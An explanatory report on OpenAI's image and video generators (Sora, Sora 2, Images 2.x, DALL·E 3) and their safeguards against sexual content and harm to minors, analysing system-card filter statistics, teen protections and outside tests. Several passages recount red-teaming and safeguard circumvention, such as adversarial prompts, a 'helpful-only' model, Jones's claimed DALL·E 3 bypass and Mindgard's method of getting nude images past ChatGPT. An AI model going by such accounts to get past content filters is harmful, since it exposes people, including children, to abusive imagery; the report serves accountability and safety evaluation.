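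The over-refusal rates also overstate the inconvenience to ordinary users, because such tests concentrate on requests near the boundary of what is allowed. When OpenAI tested prompts meant to resemble real-world use, across all its safety categories, the system refused only 0.7% of acceptable requests with both layers active.

#### The two versions of Sora

The first Sora's checks on requests and uploads stopped 97.25% of the violating samples. Adding the checks on finished videos raised the total to 97.59%, a difference of about one sample, which is little evidence that those checks helped much against adult nudity. For Images 2.0, the check on images caught more violations than the check on prompts did, but that test covered every category of harm.

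OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters with thousands of prompts that its testers had developed to get around the safeguards. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI generated videos from these prompts with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which produces material without the usual refusals, and measured how many the production filters blocked. The filters blocked 98.40% of unsafe videos that used a real person's likeness, compared with 96.04% of other unsafe videos. They also blocked fewer acceptable videos when a real person's likeness was used. OpenAI applied additional safeguards to videos of real people, which probably explains at least the higher blocking rate for unsafe videos.

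#### Images 2.5 and a difference of three prompts

For Sunburst, an Images 2.5 model, 0.52% of sexual prompts ended with an unsafe image that a user would have seen, a quarter of the 2.07% for Images 2.0. OpenAI doesn't state how many sexual prompts it used, but all the published percentages fit a total of 193, which would mean one such image for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0.

OpenAI compared the systems with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where two systems had different outcomes. If the prompt that got past Sunburst also got past Images 2.0, the systems differed on three prompts, and Sunburst did better on all of them. Three coin tosses all land on the same side a quarter of the time, so this result could easily be chance. If the prompt that got past Sunburst did not get past Images 2.0, the evidence is weaker still. OpenAI notes that no difference in unsafe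 images shown was statistically significant in this or any other category.

One failure in 193 is also consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 3% on such prompts. The test is evidence that Images 2.5 blocks most attempts at sexual images, but it can't establish that Images 2.5 is four times as safe as Images 2.0.

Safety also depends on blocking far more for sexual prompts than for other prompts. Across all categories, 77.0% of Sunburst's tests ended with a safe image and 21.9% with a block. For sexual prompts, only 10.4% ended with a safe image and 89.1% with a block. If the blocking failed, little else would prevent these prompts from producing prohibited images.

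### The missing figure for minors

None of these system cards gives a blocking rate for sexual images of minors. The name of Sora 2's sexual-content category specifies adults. The other cards' categories are called "nudity and suggestive content", "erotic content" or "sexual", and OpenAI doesn't say whether they include prompts about minors. The ban on testing with CSAM is an obvious reason for the missing rate.

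In its moderation documents, OpenAI gives a score for this category only for text. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that the company's public moderation tool scores 0.872 for detecting sexual text about minors and 0.950 for sexual text in general. These scores summarize precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect classifier would score 1. They depend partly on how common each category is in the test data, so they don't prove that sexual text about minors is harder to detect. The first Sora used a version of the same classifier on images and video as well.

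The results on adult content still provide some indirect evidence, because a filter that blocks explicit images should block an explicit image of a minor even if it gets the person's age wrong. The stricter treatment of minors offers a second chance to catch such an image.

The evidence is weaker for images that sexualize a child without being explicit. The same pose or clothing might be acceptable in a picture of an adult, so the system has to recognize that the person is under 18. The tests of the under-18 classifiers are more relevant here, but they measured how well the classifiers labeled existing pictures, most of them apparently harmless. They did not measure whether a generator would refuse to sexualize a child.

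Readers also can't use the published rates to calculate the number of failures in everyday use. The tests used prompts designed to cause violations, and OpenAI warns that the results don't reflect how often such prompts occur. An estimate would require the number of real attempts to make sexual images of minors and the share that succeed, and the system cards include neither. OpenAI says people make more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT and its image models for developers, so even a failure in one image per million would mean more than 3,000 failures a week.

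## Sora 2's protections for teenagers and the failures reported

The first Sora was a video tool for adults. Sora 2, released on September 30, 2025, was open to anyone aged 13 or over and came with a social app, so teenagers could make videos, watch strangers' videos and appear in other people's. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described the model as more realistic than earlier ones, with synchronized dialogue and sound effects.

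These changes created problems that an image generator doesn't have. A line of dialogue can give a harmless picture a sexual meaning, and a feed can show one bad video to thousands of people. Sora 2 also let users record their face and voice as a "cameo", later called a character, and allow others to put it into new videos. Classmates could therefore make realistic videos of a 14-year-old who gave them access.

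### How Sora 2 treated teenagers

Some of Sora 2's protections depended on the user's age and others on the age of the person in the video. OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to users it believed might be under 18 and limited their ability to create some kinds of age-inappropriate material. If its classifiers detected a possible minor in an upload or a cameo, anything made from it faced even tighter thresholds than those for teenage users, whatever the user's age. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds or list what the tighter ones blocked.

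#### The feed

At launch, OpenAI aimed to apply its under-18 rules to the public feed for every viewer. The advantage was that OpenAI didn't need to know a viewer's age, so a 14-year-old who had registered as an adult would have seen the same feed as other teenagers.

By February 2026, OpenAI had changed its description. *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) describes a feed suitable for all users, with harmful or age-inappropriate content "filtered out for teen accounts". If only teen accounts had that filter, it would not have applied to a teenager registered as an adult. OpenAI promised less in this description than in the earlier one, though it didn't announce a change and both may describe the same system.

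OpenAI might remove material from the feed, including graphic sexual content, bullying, promotion of illegal drugs and dangerous challenges that minors were likely to imitate. The list does not separately mention sexualized depictions of minors, which the usage policies already banned throughout the app. Automated tools scanned everything in the feed, while staff handled users' reports and looked for problems the tools missed. Because every post was made inside Sora, OpenAI could check the request as well as the finished video, which gave it an advantage over TikTok.

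#### Messages, scrolling and parental controls

According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the app did not recommend teenagers' profiles to adults, and adults could not start message conversations with teenagers. The published messaging rule did not cover conversations that a teenager started with an adult. It also did not restrict messages between teenagers, who are the most likely people to bully a classmate.

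Teenagers had default limits on continuous scrolling. Parents who linked their account to their child's could use ChatGPT to control those limits, turn off direct messages and choose a feed that was not personalized. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that either the parent or the teenager could send the invitation to link accounts, but the other had to accept it. If the teenager later undid the link, OpenAI notified the parent.

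Parents could remove image generation from a teenager's ChatGPT account altogether. The controls for Sora had no equivalent switch for making videos.

#### Age prediction

Protections tied to an account work only if the account records the user's correct age. When Sora 2 launched, OpenAI was building a system for ChatGPT that would predict whether a user was under 18 and apply the teenage settings when the user's age was uncertain. It also said it was investing in age prediction for Sora. Six months later, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) described the app's safeguards but did not mention age prediction, so it is unclear whether Sora ever used it.

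### Photographs of friends and family

In that post, dated March 23, 2026, OpenAI also loosened its rules on photographs. Users could now turn pictures of family and friends into videos if they declared that they had the right to upload the pictures and that the people shown had consented.

| Date | Photographs of adults | Photographs of children |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, first Sora | Restricted | Rejected |
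| September 2025, Sora 2 | Restricted, though users could appear through cameos | Restricted, with tighter thresholds if a minor seemed to appear |
| March 2026, Sora 2 | Allowed with declared consent | Allowed with declared consent, under tighter limits than for adults |

This kind of declaration can make an honest user reconsider, and it gives the company grounds to punish users who lie. It can't stop someone who is willing to lie, so protecting children in photographs depended on the classifiers and the tighter limits. OpenAI applied those limits to "kids and young-looking persons", which also covered people whose age was hard to judge. OpenAI did not specify what users could no longer make from such a picture, or whether a parent could consent for a child.

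All videos made from photographs of people had stricter limits than videos made with characters. People who recorded a character had chosen to take part, and they could see every video that used it, including other users' drafts. They could also delete those videos or withdraw permission. OpenAI described no similar rights for someone whose photograph a friend had uploaded, although videos made from photographs of people always carried a watermark when shared.

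Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026) notes that OpenAI's post gave no external evaluation data. Outsiders had little time to produce any, because OpenAI announced Sora's closure the next day and shut down the app about a month later.

### Sexual meaning without an explicit frame

Press accounts described Sora 2 videos of AI-generated children that had sexual undertones and spread to TikTok. Such videos can break OpenAI's ban on sexualizing children without containing anything a nudity filter would recognize.

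A parody from the week of Sora 2's launch shows how hard moderation can be. Futurism, an online technology magazine, reported that the video imitated a 1990s television commercial for a toy island. It alluded to Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier accused of sex trafficking underage girls to his Caribbean island. Much of it would have looked like an ordinary toy advertisement to someone who had never heard of Epstein. A moderator could reasonably decide that it sexualized children or that it mocked a man accused of abusing them.

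A classifier that scores single frames can't distinguish a suggestive video from a real toy commercial if their frames look the same. Both will get the same score, so no threshold will block one and allow the other. CSAM classifiers are no better suited to the task, because they detect imagery of abuse and the video may contain none.

For Sora 2, OpenAI checked video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scenes, and it ran a safety reasoning monitor on finished videos. A monitor that considers words and pictures together is more likely to notice innuendo, but it would still have to distinguish innuendo from satire and from an innocent scene that could be read crudely. OpenAI published no test on this kind of material.

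Some of the context is added only after the system has made its decision. A user can download an innocuous video and post it on TikTok with a suggestive caption, and commenters may add to the effect. OpenAI acknowledged that some misuse of Sora 2 was "more contextual" and required additional information to evaluate. It had been blunter about the first Sora, writing that preventing every form of contextually problematic content was neither practical nor advisable. Its example was a protest scene passed off as a real event, but the same difficulty applies to sexualized depictions of minors.

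Once a video had left the app, OpenAI's feed rules no longer applied to it. The company could still trace the video with internal search tools that matched images and sound to videos made with Sora. This could help OpenAI find the account responsible, but removing the copy was up to TikTok.

404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* found accounts on TikTok and X devoted to such videos. One X account had posted dozens since mid-October 2025, most of them featuring a "teenage girl". 404 Media presented the videos as violations of the rules on violent content, so they are evidence that Sora 2 depicted violence against apparent minors, not that it sexualized them. Some titles gave the victims' ages or school settings, but a check inside Sora would not have had access to titles added on X either.

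### Tests with teenagers' accounts

Two advocacy groups examined Sora 2 in its first two months. Both were mainly interested in what the app let teenagers do and see.

#### Common Sense Media's rating

On October 23, Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, rated Sora an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers. It gave ChatGPT the milder rating "High Risk" and judged Sora's safety systems significantly weaker than ChatGPT's, even on teen accounts. According to its assessment, Sora could make cheerful videos about suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and risky behavior without offering crisis resources.

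Cameos were another major concern because friends could put a teenager into scenes that the teenager had never agreed to. Common Sense Media found that users could easily get around the measures against downloading other people's cameos. OpenAI promised that users could withdraw permission at any time, but doing so doesn't delete copies of a video that someone has already saved.

Common Sense Media also criticized Sora 2's parental controls. Parents couldn't see what their children were making or who had access to the children's cameos, and they received no alerts about worrying material. The criticism carries some weight because the group had advised OpenAI on ChatGPT's parental controls. Robbie Torney, who runs its AI programs, had called those controls "a good starting point" less than a month earlier.

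#### Ekō's 22 videos

Ekō, a group that campaigns for corporate accountability, tested the app with four new accounts registered to boys and girls aged 13 and 14. Futurism's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings* reports that the researchers made 22 harmful videos using simple prompts.

Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content*, published on November 21, 2025, describes videos of drug abuse, self-harm, school shootings and racist caricatures. Some videos showed Black boys as armed or aggressive although the request had not mentioned race. Futurism also mentions a video in which Black teenagers chant a sexual insult about themselves. That video comes closest to sexualizing minors, but neither account presents the sexualization of minors as a finding of the test.

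The feed also recommended antisemitic, racist and violent content to the accounts within minutes of sign-up. Ekō documented simulated sexual violence as well, but did not give the apparent ages of the people shown. Even if they were all adults, a 13-year-old should not have seen it, because OpenAI had promised that the feed would follow its under-18 rules.

Age prediction would not have prevented any of this, because Ekō had told OpenAI that the users were 13 or 14. Either the stricter thresholds for teenagers failed to catch the material or they didn't cover it.

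The figure of 22 doesn't give a failure rate, because Ekō's release doesn't include the number of requests that Sora refused. The filters would have stopped about a quarter of the requests if the researchers made 30, and about 98% if they made 1,000. The higher rate would be in line with OpenAI's own tests, in which Sora 2's filters blocked 95.1% of violent videos and 99.7% of those involving self-harm. Ekō's statement that "even basic prompts" worked suggests that the number of requests was closer to 30, but Ekō is a campaigning group and has an interest in presenting the failures as easy to produce.

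Neither Ekō's release nor Futurism's article includes a reply from OpenAI. In a later account of the feed, the company defended its approach in general terms, arguing that too many restrictions can stifle creativity and acknowledging that it would not get the balance right from the start. It planned to block material in advance where the risks were highest and otherwise to rely partly on users' reports. This meant that some 13-year-olds using the feed would see harmful videos before anyone took them down.

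### The complaints about DALL·E 3

The best-documented complaints about OpenAI's image generators came from Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, which used DALL·E 3 in its own products. On December 1, 2023, Jones told his managers that he had found a way around the model's safeguards. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, he also reported it through Microsoft's internal security system, and Microsoft closed the case the same day, saying the problem didn't affect its network or accounts and suggesting that he contact OpenAI.

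Jones sent OpenAI the details on December 9 and said he received no answer. Five days later he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL·E 3, but deleted it after his manager told him Microsoft's lawyers demanded its removal. On January 30, 2024, he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general.

OpenAI told GeekWire that it had investigated the report immediately and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said the same of the filters in its own products. Jones disputed Microsoft's account of how it had handled his report. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the technique worked, because the companies' denials rest on their own investigations.

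Jones's next complaint, which did not depend on any special technique, was about Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image tool based on DALL·E 3. He sent it to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, in March 2024. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, reports his claim that the tool sometimes added sexually objectified women to pictures in response to harmless requests. Other images involved violence, underage drinking and drug use. According to the news site Quartz, Jones also said he had used the tool to make pictures of teenagers with assault rifles.

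None of these accounts shows that DALL·E 3 sexualized minors. The sexual images they describe showed women, while the complaints about minors concerned alcohol, drugs and guns. Jones's January letter also cited explicit fake images of Taylor Swift, another adult, as an example of the abuse he had feared, though Microsoft said at the time that the images' origin was unclear.

The unsolicited images still matter for child safety. If a model adds sexual content that nobody asked for, checking the request won't catch it, because the request is innocent. Only a check on the finished image can stop it, and that would also be true if the image showed a child.

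Jones provided evidence that such checks can work. He told O'Brien that the core problem lay in OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the issues he had found in Copilot Designer. So the two products behaved differently, despite using the same generator, because their owners had put different filters around it. This offers some reassurance about ChatGPT, but less about other companies' apps that use OpenAI's models.

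### ChatGPT's images in 2026

In June 2026, researchers at Mindgard, an AI security testing company, showed that they could get ChatGPT to produce disturbing images of AI-generated adults. Some of the images included nudity and sexual posing. Earlier research had shown that users could manipulate ChatGPT into making nude fakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but the researchers demonstrated to the BBC that another method still worked. OpenAI responded that it was monitoring the issue and adding further protections.

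Mindgard's results show that a determined tester could get sexual images past ChatGPT's filters months after the disputes over DALL·E 3 and Sora 2. Because the tests used adults, they don't show whether the additional checks for minors would have worked, and the law discourages anyone from testing those checks.

ChatGPT did better in a comparison that Reuters made while investigating Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok produced sexualized images for 29 of the 43 prompts in one batch. ChatGPT and models from Google and Meta declined to produce any images when given identical or near-identical prompts. These results are compatible with Mindgard's, because a system can refuse one set of requests and still be vulnerable to someone who searches for a weakness.

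In October 2026, after Sora had closed, a watchdog group concluded that some safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's product for younger users, did not work as intended. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that the group called the chatbot an "unacceptable risk" to children, the label Common Sense Media had given Sora a year earlier. The finding is about the safety of children who use ChatGPT and is not evidence that it makes sexual images of them.

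### Criticism when Sora closed

The reported reasons for Sora's closure were commercial, and OpenAI did not present the closure as a response to any of these failures. The company said its Sora team would turn to research for robotics, according to Field (2026) in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*.

The commercial motive angered Sam Gregory, the executive director of Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI. He told Field that things seemed to change only for business reasons and not because of real harm. He worried mainly that Sora had made it normal for people to doubt whether the videos they see are real, and less about the safety of children in particular. He warned that the consequences would "reverberate even if the app is gone". The closure did not remove videos that users had already copied to TikTok and X.
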